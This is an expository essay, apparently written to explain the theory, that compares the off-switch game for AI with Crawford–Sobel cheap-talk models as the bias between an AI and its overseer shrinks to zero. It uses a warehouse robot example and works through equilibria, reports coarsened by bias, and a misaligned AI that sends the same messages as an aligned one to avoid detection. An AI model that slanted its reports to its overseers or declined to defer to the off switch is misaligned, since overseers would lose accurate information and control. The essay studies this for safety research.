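# Whether off-switch results for perfectly aligned AI are the limit of cheap talk as bias goes to zero

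## The two models and what it means for one to be the limit of the other

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. The standard model comes from the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), who asked in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much a well-informed adviser reveals to a decision-maker with somewhat different goals. The off-switch game is a newer model from AI safety research. In it, a machine can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a human to permit the action or switch the machine off, and researchers ask when it will wait. The best-known results assume that human and machine have exactly the same payoff, which in cheap talk terms is a bias of zero.

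Nobody expects to build an AI system whose goals exactly match a person's. If the results at zero bias also hold approximately at a very small bias, they apply to nearly aligned systems. Otherwise, they apply only when the bias is exactly zero.

### A robot, an operator and a broken shelf

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example with most of the relevant features. A robot arm in a warehouse proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reaching grasp. The floor operator has no training in robotics and cannot read the robot's sensors, which show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will probably bring the stack down into the aisle. The robot can go ahead or ask first, and the operator can stop it only if it asks.

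The robot and the operator share one payoff. A grasp from a sound shelf gains 430, and a grasp from a broken one loses 840. Before she hears anything, the operator puts the chance of a broken shelf at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot proceed. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken, the operator stops the grasp when it asks, and the stack stays up. But if she does not treat a question as evidence about the shelf, she keeps her estimate of 49 and lets the grasp go ahead. The robot then gains nothing by asking, and the stack falls.

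Neither the operator nor the robot can fix this alone. If the operator privately decided to stop the robot whenever it asked, nothing would change, because the robot never asks. If the robot began to ask, it would lose 100 by asking and then be told "go ahead". Tong calls the resulting harm the price of communication that is not credible, and it arises even though the two want exactly the same thing.

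### The cheap-talk model

The *state*, written θ, is the fact that matters for the decision. Here it is the condition of the shelf. The *sender* knows the state and reports on it, and the *receiver* hears the report and decides. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each party, where the receiver uses Bayes' rule to draw conclusions from messages and neither party gains by changing only its own strategy.

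Most of the theory uses a decision that comes in degrees. Suppose the operator sets the speed of the grasp, a, and θ is the fastest speed the shelf can bear. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the uniform–quadratic model the payoffs are:

- receiver: −(a − θ)²
- sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The operator does best when a equals θ. The robot does best when a equals θ + b, so the *bias* b is the difference between the robot's ideal speed and the operator's. With b = 0.01 and a shelf that can bear a speed of 0.50, the robot's ideal is 0.51. At b = 0 the two formulas coincide and the parties are in a *common-payoff game*, where all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. A perfectly aligned adviser is therefore the b = 0 member of a family of advisers that differ only in b.

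Under *full revelation*, the receiver learns the state exactly, so the *receiver loss*, her expected squared error, is zero. In a *babbling equilibrium*, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, which gives the sender no reason to make them informative. The receiver's best action is then always a = 1/2, and her loss is 1/12. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT game theory course, that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium and that a fully revealing one exists when sender and receiver have common interests. Both extremes are therefore equilibria at zero bias. For a known positive bias, Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state.

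Models closely related to cheap talk differ in who can commit in advance. If the receiver can commit to a rule for turning messages into actions, the problem is delegation, and if the sender can commit to a rule for what it will disclose, the problem is Bayesian persuasion. The problem also changes when the sender has hard evidence, since a robot that could show the operator a photograph of the broken bracket would not need her trust. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in advisers built on language models, argues that cheap talk is a better starting point than persuasion for these systems, because they usually speak after seeing the input and cannot bind themselves to a disclosure policy that an outsider could verify. That seems right for a deployed model acting alone, but a developer who publishes and enforces rules for a model's reports comes closer to providing that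 commitment.

### Who holds the information in the off-switch game

In the original game, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human has the private information instead. A robot considers an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If the robot acts at once, both receive U, and if it shuts itself down, both receive 0. If it waits, the human chooses between these two outcomes. The main theorem is that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or shutting itself down.

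In the off-switch model, the human knows the decisive fact and also controls the off switch, so no adviser needs to persuade anyone. A robot that waits hands the decision to someone better informed who has the same goal. The theorem is about who should decide, not whether anyone would report truthfully to a decision-maker who knows less.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recast the game with the human as sender and the robot as receiver. The human's messages are her stated preferences between pairs of options, which the robot uses to estimate what she values before it chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. Because the robot maximises her payoff, she has no incentive to lie to it. They allow an exception in a single round, where a human who makes random errors might gain from a false report that offsets a coming mistake. This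 version has honest cheap talk from human to machine, whereas the worry in the warehouse is about what the machine tells the human.

The AI becomes a sender only when it also knows something the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each party see part of the state, and one version adds a round of messages modeled explicitly as cheap talk. Before the AI acts, shuts down or waits, it can report what it has seen. Tong's robot differs slightly because its question costs 100 and hands over the decision as well as conveying information.

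| | Cheap-talk model | Original off-switch game | Off-switch game with messages and private information on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the decisive fact | Sender | Human | Each party knows a part |
| Who makes the final decision | Receiver | AI, or the human if the AI waits | AI, or the human if the AI waits |
| What the AI can report | Whatever it likes, if it is the sender | Its proposed action, with no private facts behind it | What it has observed |
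| Payoffs | Differ by the bias b | Identical | Identical |
| What theorists look for | All equilibria | The robot's best choice, given how the human behaves | The pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff |

The last row omits a difference between the models. Garber and colleagues study *optimal policy pairs*, the pairs of strategies that earn the highest expected payoff in a common-payoff game. An optimal pair is always an equilibrium, but many equilibria are not optimal, such as the one with the silent robot and the inattentive operator. By studying optimal pairs, they assume that the parties have already found the best way of working together, which cheap-talk theorists treat as something to argue for.

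The uniform–quadratic model also has a continuum of states and actions, whereas an off switch has two positions and Garber and colleagues assume finitely many states. Wolitzky works through an example with quadratic payoffs and the four states 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, full revelation fails because a sender who sees 0 would rather have the receiver believe it is 1/4. With a bias below 1/8, that lie would overshoot the sender's ideal by more than honesty falls short of it, so full revelation is still possible. The threshold falls as the grid of states gets finer, and it reaches zero with a continuum. An off-switch game with few states may therefore look more robust to small biases than the situation it represents.

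### Four meanings of a continuous limit

We can test whether one game is the limit of another by comparing the value that some feature of the game approaches as the bias shrinks to zero with its value when the bias is zero. If the two values agree, that feature is continuous at zero. The answer depends on the feature, and four features matter here.

**Does the best equilibrium approach full revelation?** *Truthful AI Advisors* gives benchmark partitions for the uniform–quadratic model. The most informative equilibrium has two intervals at a bias of 0.12, three at 0.08, four at 0.04 and seven at 0.01, so the reports become finer as the bias shrinks. But the widest of the seven intervals still covers more than a quarter of all possible states, so a sender whose ideal action differs from the receiver's by only 0.01 can leave the receiver with a very rough idea of where θ lies.

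**Does the receiver's loss go to zero, and how fast?** The rate determines how much the human gains from reducing the AI's bias, b. If the loss shrank in proportion to b², cutting the bias to a tenth would cut the loss to a hundredth; if it shrank in proportion to b, the loss would fall only to a tenth. The rate also matters when comparing listening with the human's alternatives, such as letting the AI decide, because near zero bias the comparison depends on which loss falls faster.

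**Does the whole set of equilibria converge?** Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero, so it remains as the bias shrinks. The set can also change abruptly at zero, if the common-payoff game has equilibria that are not close to any equilibrium at small positive bias. Looking only at the best equilibrium would miss both facts. They matter in practice, as in the warehouse example, where the stack fell even though the operator and robot had no conflict of interest.

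**Does the AI still defer?** To *defer* is to take the action of waiting for the human's decision and leaving the off switch working, rather than to send a message. In the original game, the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks its action might either help or harm. This preference weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If waiting is clearly better, the robot can still prefer it when its goals differ slightly from the human's, but if waiting is only barely better, the same difference may change its choice.

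When the human and the AI both have private information, deference also depends on communication. Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always defers. This result requires that the human can take the AI's report at face value, which is doubtful if the AI is biased.

### Three kinds of small misalignment

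"Nearly aligned" is also ambiguous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule out any inherent conflict between human and robot, in contrast to economic models of employer and employee, and Garber and colleagues list common payoffs among the assumptions that future work should relax. There are at least three ways to relax that assumption, each of which could be called small.

The simplest case is a small bias that both parties know about. The operator knows that the robot likes to go 0.01 too fast, the robot knows that she knows, and so on, which game theorists call *common knowledge*. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) studies this case in a general form. The bias may vary from state to state, and Dilmé writes it as a size multiplied by a shape, then lets the size shrink while the shape stays fixed. A robot that exaggerates only about heavy loads has a different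 shape of bias from one that exaggerates about everything, even if the largest exaggeration is the same. Dilmé mostly analyzes efficient equilibria, those that no other equilibrium improves on for both parties. One reason Dilmé gives is that they set a lower bound on the damage strategic communication does.

Another possibility is a small probability of a large bias. Suppose 99 robots in 100 share the operator's goals and the last cares only about throughput. Making such robots rarer can bring the average bias as close to zero as one likes, but no individual robot is slightly misaligned. When a robot reports that a shelf is sound, the operator has to allow for the chance that it is one that would say this about any shelf. *Friend or Foe* (2025) examines a problem of this type, in which a designer faces an AI that may be aligned or misaligned, and either type can send cheap-talk messages.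 In that model, the misaligned AI sends each message as often as the aligned one does, so counting its messages would not expose it.

The last kind is a small bias whose exact size is not common knowledge. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, suppose that everyone knows the bias lies between −ε and ε, for some small ε, but that the parties may disagree about where. They suggest this could happen when each side estimates the bias from its own data. Both parties would then know that both estimates are close to the truth, but the estimates would differ. Earlier economists had studied a bias that only the sender knows, but they assumed that both parties knew the probabilities of its possible values, which leaves much less room for disagreement about what the other side believes.

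Miura and Yamashita give the example of a letter of recommendation. An employer who suspects exaggeration discounts the words "very good". A sincere recommender who expects this writes "extremely good" instead, which gives employers still more reason to doubt such words. The receiver's misreading and the sender's misprediction reinforce each other, even though both know that any real difference in their goals is tiny. This process cannot begin when the bias is common knowledge, because in any given equilibrium the receiver reads each message exactly as the sender intends it.

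## 1982: Why any known bias turns an exact report into intervals

A bias that both parties know exactly cannot cause the kind of misreading that Miura and Yamashita describe, but it still makes communication less precise. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling noted that cheap talk works differently when two parties want the same thing than when they want opposite things. According to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led Crawford and Sobel to their model.

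### Why exact reports fail

Suppose the warehouse robot has a bias of 0.02 and the operator believes every number it reports. The shelf can bear a speed of 0.50. If the robot reports 0.50, she sets 0.50, and the robot's payoff is −(0.02)², or −0.0004. If it reports 0.52, she sets 0.52, which is the robot's ideal speed, and its payoff is zero. With a bias of b, the lie raises the robot's payoff by b², so a bias of 0.001 would give a gain of one millionth. The model has no penalty for lying, so even that gain is enough to make the robot lie.

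Although the operator knows the bias, she can't correct for it by deducting 0.02 from every number she hears, because the robot would then report 0.54 to get 0.52. Whatever fixed amount she deducts, the robot does best to add that amount plus another 0.02. Changing the code doesn't help either, because in any language with a separate message for each state, a robot in state θ would rather send the message for θ + b. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017), a lecture on the theory and the experiments that followed it, presents the problem as a contradiction. If the receiver followed the sender's advice exactly, the sender would slant it, and the receiver would then be wrong to follow it exactly.

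### Why nearly exact reports fail too

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Sobel 2007), gives a short argument that even a tiny bias blurs the reports more than slightly, so the operator cannot learn the state to within, say, 0.001.

For any two speeds that the operator sometimes chooses in equilibrium, the robot prefers the lower speed in some states and the higher speed in others, so there is a state t between those states where it is indifferent. With quadratic payoffs, the robot's ideal speed in state t, which is t + b, is halfway between the two speeds. In states above t, the robot never sends the message that leads to the lower speed. When the operator hears that message, she therefore knows that the shelf can bear at most t, and she never chooses a speed above t. So the lower speed is at least b below the halfway point, and the higher speed is at least b above it.

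Any two speeds used in equilibrium are therefore at least 2b apart. With a bias of 0.02, at most 26 such speeds fit between 0 and 1, so the operator's actions cannot follow the state continuously. The actual number of speeds is much smaller than 26.

### How long each interval is

Since higher states lead to higher speeds, the states that lead to any one speed form an interval, or *cell*. The robot's report reveals only which of N cells contains the state. The wording doesn't matter, so the robot could name the cell or pick any number inside it, provided the operator understands both the same way.

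The operator's best action is the average of the states that the report leaves possible. If the state is uniformly distributed, that average is the midpoint of the reported interval.

The robot must be indifferent at each boundary between two cells. If it strictly preferred the upper cell's speed there, it would also prefer it in states just below the boundary, and it would report the upper cell in those states too. Let the lower cell have length ℓ and the upper cell length m. The two midpoints are then ℓ/2 below the boundary and m/2 above it. The robot's ideal speed is b above the boundary, so indifference requires

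ℓ/2 + b = m/2 − b, which gives m = ℓ + 4b.

Each cell is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the cells were equal in length, a robot at the boundary between two of them would always choose the upper one, because its ideal is slightly nearer to the upper cell's midpoint. Making the upper cell longer moves that midpoint away until the robot is indifferent between the two.

These boundary conditions are enough for an equilibrium. In every other state, the robot prefers the speed nearest its ideal, which is the speed for its own cell. If the robot sent an unexpected message, the operator could read it as one of the usual ones, so the robot would gain nothing by sending it.

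The lengths must add up to 1. If the first cell has length ℓ₁, the others exceed it by 4b, 8b and so on up to 4b(N − 1), and so

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

A cell must have positive length, so an equilibrium with N cells exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* solves this inequality for the largest possible number of cells:

N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

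where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Two cells require 4b < 1, so only babbling remains once the bias b reaches 1/4. If one report meant "this shelf can bear almost nothing" and a second covered every other shelf, the operator would respond to the first with a speed near 0 and to the second with a speed near 1/2. A robot with a bias of 1/4 or more wants a speed of at least 1/4 even when the shelf can bear nothing. That speed is at least as close to 1/2 as to 0, so the robot would never choose the first report over the second.

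### A bias of 0.02

With b = 0.02 and five cells, each cell is 0.08 longer than the one before it. The extra length in the later cells totals 2 × 0.02 × 5 × 4 = 0.80. Dividing the remaining 0.20 equally among the five cells gives a first cell of length 0.04.

| Speeds the shelf can bear | Length of cell | Speed the operator sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
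| 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

At the boundary of 0.36, for example, the robot's ideal speed is 0.38. The neighboring speeds of 0.26 and 0.50 are both 0.12 away from it, so the robot is indifferent between them, as required.

The reports are precise about weak shelves and vague about strong ones. Dilmé explains that a sender with an upward bias has a reason to overstate the state unless higher states are communicated more coarsely. If a robot would like to go faster, the operator can believe its report that a shelf is very weak, but has more reason to doubt its report that a shelf is strong.

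The vagueness can hurt the robot as well. If the shelf can bear 0.65, the robot wants a speed of 0.67, but reporting the top cell gets it 0.82 and reporting the next cell down gets it 0.50. It chooses 0.82, which is faster than it wants.

The operator might try to get more detail by splitting the top cell at 0.78. A robot at 0.78 would be indifferent between the two halves, whose midpoints are 0.71 and 0.89. But the boundary at 0.64 would no longer hold. A robot at 0.63 wants 0.65, which is much closer to the new speed of 0.71 than to 0.50, so it would now report the higher cell. Every lower boundary would have to shift down in turn, and there isn't enough room for six cells. Even if the first had no length, the other five would need lengths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20.

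### Smaller biases

With the bias halved to 0.01, the seven cells meet at about 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514 and 0.737. A robot whose shelf can bear 0.74 and one whose shelf can bear 1.00 both report the top cell, so the operator sets a speed of about 0.87 for both. At either end of that cell, her error is about 13 times the bias that causes it.

| Bias | Largest number of cells | Shortest cell | Longest cell |
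|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.003 | 0.087 |

There are few cells because each is 4b longer than the one before, so the later cells take up most of the range. For a small bias, the number of cells, N(b), is close to the square root of 1/(2b), so doubling it requires cutting the bias to about a quarter. The length of the shortest cell goes up and down as the bias changes, because it depends on how much of the range the increments leave.

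### Less informative equilibria, and what people do

N(b) is only the maximum number of cells. With a bias of 0.02, there are also equilibria with four, three, two and one. The two-cell equilibrium divides the range at 0.46, and the one-cell equilibrium is babbling. The general theorem likewise gives an equilibrium for every number of cells from one up to the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, showed by a counterexample that the original proof contained incorrect statements, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. Wolitzky places the error in the step from an equilibrium with N cells to one with N − 1. In the uniform–quadratic model that step is easy, because if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1, it is also below 1 for every smaller N.

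Before the state is known, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky shows that in every equilibrium of the quadratic case, the sender's expected payoff is the receiver's minus b². The sender's temptation to lie makes the reports vague, but in equilibrium it doesn't deceive the receiver, who allows for the bias when she interprets each report. The bias therefore gains the sender nothing on average. Crawford notes that both would do better if the sender could commit to telling the truth.

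Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) with states, messages and actions numbered 1 to 5. With a bias of 1, the most informative equilibrium distinguishes only state 1 from the rest, and with a bias of 2 there is only babbling. Participants' messages followed the state more closely than either equilibrium predicts, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Crawford's preferred explanation is that people reason through only a few steps of exaggeration and discounting. A sender adds b because she expects to be believed, a receiver subtracts b because he expects her to add it, and few go much further. Communication did become less informative as the bias grew, so the experiment supports the direction of the theory's prediction better than the exact cells.

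### What the general theorem assumes

Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers many payoff functions and distributions besides the uniform–quadratic ones. The receiver's best action doesn't have to be the midpoint of a cell, and the cells don't have to lengthen by a constant amount, but the sender must still be indifferent at each boundary. Some of the theorem's other assumptions matter a great deal for off switches and for very small biases.

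Payoffs are smooth, and each party has a single ideal action in each state. The receiver can also choose from a continuous range of actions, so a slight change in her beliefs leads to a slight change in what she does. For an operator who can only permit an action or stop it, a slight change in beliefs usually has no effect, but it can reverse her decision when she is nearly indifferent between the two.

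The bias also has the same sign everywhere. The sender's ideal action exceeds the receiver's by at least some fixed amount in every state, and the proof that there are finitely many cells depends on that minimum. Dilmé cites Alonso and Matouschek (2008), who show that equilibria with infinitely many messages may exist when the bias varies linearly with the state. For example, suppose the robot and the operator agree at 0.50, but the robot wants to go too fast on stronger shelves and too slow on weaker ones, by one eighth of the state's distance from 0.50. Then there can be infinitely many cells, with boundaries on both sides of 0.50 at distances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. At the 0.75 boundary, the robot's ideal speed is 0.78125, exactly halfway between 0.6875 and 0.875, the speeds for the two neighboring cells. The bias in this example never exceeds 1/16, and a constant bias of 1/16 would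 allow only three cells. Although this example has infinitely many cells, the two outermost each cover a quarter of the range.

The theorem also needs a continuum of states, because full revelation can survive a small bias when there are gaps between states, as in Wolitzky's four-state example. With a bias of 0.01, gaps of 0.02 are wide enough. The gaps must be between the states themselves. If shelves still varied continuously, requiring the robot to round its reports to the nearest 0.05 wouldn't make it honest, because just below each cutoff it would round up when it should round down.

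Finally, the bias is common knowledge. Crawford points out that the absence of systematic deception in equilibrium depends on the receiver knowing the sender's preferences. The operator needs the value of b to work out what a report means. In the most informative equilibrium, the second-lowest report means "between 0.04 and 0.16" if the bias is 0.02, and "between 0.023 and 0.086" if it is 0.01. Suppose the operator believes the bias is 0.02, but it is actually 0.01 and the robot thinks she knows this. She would respond to the second-lowest report by setting a speed of 0.10, which is more than any shelf in the robot's intended interval can bear.

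## 1982 to 2008: Many equilibria at zero bias, and attempts to rule out the uninformative ones

At zero bias, babbling is an equilibrium alongside full revelation. The robot has no reason to exaggerate, but if the operator ignores its reports and always sets 0.50, it has no reason to be informative either.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to two equally likely states, two messages and two actions. Both parties receive 2 if the action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the sender tosses a coin to decide whether "high" will mean high or low, and the receiver tosses another to decide how to read it. Each then earns 1 on average. An honest sender facing that receiver also averages 1, and so does a trusting receiver facing that sender. Each would earn 2 if the sender were honest and the receiver trusting, but neither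 gains by changing alone.

### Every equilibrium at zero bias

With a positive bias b, each cell is 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0, this rule makes neighboring cells equal in length. But the argument that limited the number of cells relied on a gap of at least 2b between any two speeds, and at zero bias that gap can vanish. So we also need to check whether an equilibrium could be exact about some states and vague about others.

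Suppose the robot reports exact numbers up to 0.50 and says only "more than 0.50" about stronger shelves. The operator sets the speed to 0.75 after the vague report. A robot whose shelf can bear 0.52 would then rather report 0.50, because the speed would be 0.02 too low instead of 0.23 too high, so this arrangement is not an equilibrium.

The same thing happens in general. At the upper end of any cell of positive length ℓ that ends below 1, the state is ℓ/2 away from the cell's speed. No other speed in use can be closer to that boundary, or robots just inside the cell would switch to it. There must also be a speed exactly ℓ/2 above the boundary, or robots just outside would prefer to join the cell. That speed is the midpoint of the next cell, so the next cell also has length ℓ. Repeating the argument in both directions shows that equal cells fill the whole range. If no cell has positive length,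 the operator learns the state exactly.

At zero bias, the possible outcomes are therefore full revelation and, for every whole number N, a division into N equal cells. With N cells, the receiver's loss is the average squared distance from the midpoint of a cell of length 1/N, which is 1/(12N²).

| Number of cells | Length of each cell at zero bias | Receiver loss at zero bias | Positive biases that allow this number of cells |
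|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 | All |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0208 | Below 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0093 | Below 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0033 | Below 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0008 | Below 0.0056 |
| Full revelation | 0 | 0 | None |

### The whole set converges

Each of these outcomes is the limit of equilibria with a positive bias. For a fixed N, the first cell has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1) and the last has length 1/N + 2b(N − 1). As b goes to zero, the length of every cell approaches 1/N. The two-cell equilibrium, for example, has its boundary at 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.30 for a bias of 0.1, 0.46 for 0.02 and 0.498 for 0.001. The receiver's loss in these cases is 0.0308, 0.0212 and 0.0208.

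Equilibria approach full revelation only if the number of cells grows as the bias shrinks. An equilibrium with N cells requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1, so 2b(N − 1) is less than 1/N, and the longest cell is therefore shorter than 2/N. If the parties play the most informative equilibrium at each bias, N grows without limit as the bias goes to zero, and the length of every cell goes to zero too.

These are also the only possible limits. If we pick one equilibrium for each bias in a sequence shrinking to zero, and their outcomes approach a limit, the number of cells must either settle at some N or grow without bound. The outcomes would not converge if the number kept switching between values. If it settles at N, the limit is N equal cells. If it grows without bound, the length of the longest cell goes to zero and the limit is full revelation.

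In the uniform–quadratic model, then, the set of equilibrium outcomes changes continuously as the bias goes to zero. Perfect alignment removes the upper bound on how much the robot can reveal, but every uninformative equilibrium remains, so an operator and a robot who are babbling gain nothing when the bias falls from 0.001 to zero.

### Assuming that the parties play the best equilibrium

Economists who apply the model usually assume that the parties play the most informative equilibrium because, before the sender learns the state, both expect to do best in it. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2004) calls this reasoning unsatisfactory because it applies a principle from cooperative game theory to a setting where each party decides alone. Also, in some games with costly signals, the equilibrium that is best for both fails the standard tests of plausibility.

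Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, raise another objection. The sender already knows the state when it speaks, and senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is better. With a bias of 0.1, the two-cell equilibrium leads to speeds of 0.15 and 0.65. A robot whose shelf can bear 0.40 wants 0.50, which it gets under babbling. In the more informative two-cell equilibrium, it gets 0.65.

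This objection is weaker at zero bias. A robot whose ideal speed is 0.50 still prefers babbling, which gives it 0.50, to an equilibrium with two equal cells, which would give it 0.25 or 0.75. But full revelation gives the robot its ideal speed in every state, so it never has a reason to prefer another equilibrium. The only remaining difficulty is explaining how the two parties come to play the fully revealing one.

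The usual tools for eliminating implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling. In games with costly signals, these tools restrict what a receiver can reasonably conclude from a message that no sender is expected to send. But a babbling sender can use every message at random, so no message is unexpected and the restrictions never apply.

### Farrell's credible new messages

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, got around this by assuming that the parties already share a language. The sender can always say something new, a *neologism*, and the receiver will understand its literal meaning and only have to decide whether to believe it. A message of the form "the state is in this set" is credible if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those whose state is in the set. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

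Babbling fails Farrell's test at zero bias. Suppose the operator always sets 0.50 and the robot says, "The shelf can bear less than 1/3." If she believes it, she sets 1/6. The point halfway between 1/6 and 1/2 is 1/3, so robots with shelves below 1/3 gain from the message and all others would lose, which gives her good reason to believe it. Equilibria with N equal cells fail in the same way, with the message "less than 1/(3N)." Full revelation passes, because no robot can improve on its ideal speed. The test therefore leaves only the best outcome at zero bias.

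At any positive bias, the neologism-proofness test gives a very different result. With a bias of 0.02, the top cell of the five-cell equilibrium runs from 0.64 to 1, and the operator responds with 0.82. The robot could say, "The shelf can bear more than 0.853." If she believed this, she would respond with about 0.927, and the robots that gained would be exactly those whose shelf can bear more than 0.853. So the most informative equilibrium fails the test too. Chen and colleagues note that no equilibrium of the uniform–quadratic model is neologism-proof when there is more than one.

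Farrell's test accepts full revelation when the bias is zero but rejects every equilibrium when the bias is tiny, so it is discontinuous at zero even though the set of equilibria isn't. The violation becomes less important as the bias falls. The states that could use such a message make up the top 0.147 of the range at a bias of 0.02 and about the top 0.03 at 0.001.

The idea has some experimental support. In *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, Lai and Lim (2018) tested it in games whose messages had literal meanings. Participants played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. Senders who departed from an equilibrium did so in ways that the credibility of the new message predicted, and the receivers' behavior suggested they understood why.

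Credibility is also different from informativeness. Farrell and Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes a job applicant who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she keeps this to herself, the firm will hire her as a well-paid manager, which is worth 3 to her. If she reveals it, the firm will hire her for that task at a lower wage, which is worth 2. She reveals everything in one equilibrium, but it requires the firm to interpret even "I refuse to tell you" as naming one of the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin find ludicrous. This particular problem can't arise when payoffs are identical, because the sender never does better by keeping the receiver ignorant.

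### Whether evolution finds a good language

Another approach is to ask which ways of communicating would survive in a population. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a population that uses it would drive out any small group using something else. Wärneryd (1993), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Evolutionary Stability*, studied games in which interests coincide perfectly and players don't know in advance whether they will be senders or receivers. In these games, only meaningful communication is evolutionarily stable. When nobody listens, senders lose nothing by drifting toward informative messages. Once enough senders have done so, receivers who listen do better than those who don't.

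Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993) showed that, under a related definition, stable outcomes exist in common-interest games and must be efficient. Chen and colleagues consider this approach less promising when there is a bias, because senders in different states want different equilibria.

Even with identical payoffs, evolution can get stuck at a signaling system that isn't optimal. Wärneryd's result covers strict evolutionary stability. A weaker condition, neutral stability, requires only that newcomers do no better than the existing population. Wärneryd found that only good languages are neutrally stable too, but that result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which a sender may use different signals for the same state. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) includes them. It would be odd to exclude them, because a population in which different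 senders use different signals behaves like a mixed strategy.

Pawlowitsch found in a 2006 working paper, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, that neutrally stable languages can be ambiguous. Two states may share a signal, and two signals may stand for the same state. But a neutrally stable language can't have both an unused signal and a state that receivers never infer, and two signals can't both stand for the same two states.

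These conditions allow the following case. Brackets are equally likely to be sound, loose or broken, and each robot has a red, a green and an amber light. Every robot shows red for both loose and broken brackets. For sound ones, some robots show green and others amber. Operators read red as "broken" and the other two colors as "sound", so they are right two times in three.

Using amber for loose brackets would fix the problem. But if only one robot does this, operators take its loose brackets for sound ones. If only one operator reads amber as "loose", she misjudges every sound bracket for which other robots show amber. A small group that made both changes would understand each other perfectly, but they would mostly interact with robots and operators outside the group. The population can therefore keep using its current signals even though nobody has a conflict of interest.

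Pawlowitsch used the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model in which strategies spread in proportion to how well they do, and showed that populations can become trapped in such languages. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, adds that a positive share of all possible starting points leads to these traps.

Jäger also gives an example in which no information passes. One event happens 75% of the time and another 25%, and a correct guess is worth 1. There are two signals, one free and one with a penalty of 0.1. If senders always use the free signal and receivers always guess the common event, they earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.975 in the best equilibrium. The uninformative equilibrium is neutrally stable if receivers would read the penalized signal as the rare event less than 10% of the time, because the penalty would then exceed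 the sender's expected gain from using it. Tong's silent robot, whose question carries a penalty of 100, is in a similar position.

These models have finitely many states and treat all wrong guesses as equally bad. In the uniform–quadratic model, a near miss is much better than a large error, so the same traps need not occur. The finite models still show that players with identical payoffs can get trapped, even after a long period of adjustment.

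### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues proposed a condition, *no incentive to separate* (NITS), that works at both positive and zero bias. An equilibrium satisfies NITS if a sender in the lowest state likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome it would get if the receiver knew the state.

In the uniform–quadratic model, a robot whose shelf can bear nothing has an ideal speed of b. If the operator knew its state, she would set 0, and the robot would miss its ideal by b. In equilibrium she sets ℓ₁/2, the midpoint of the first cell. NITS therefore requires that ℓ₁/2 be no further from b than 0 is:

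|ℓ₁/2 − b| ≤ b, which gives ℓ₁ ≤ 4b.

The first cell of an N-cell equilibrium has length ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. Substituting this and rearranging gives

1 − 2bN(N − 1) ≤ 4bN, or 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1.

An equilibrium with N + 1 cells exists only if 2bN(N + 1) < 1. So an N-cell equilibrium satisfies NITS exactly when no equilibrium has N + 1 cells. Only the most informative equilibrium, which has N(b) cells, meets this condition.

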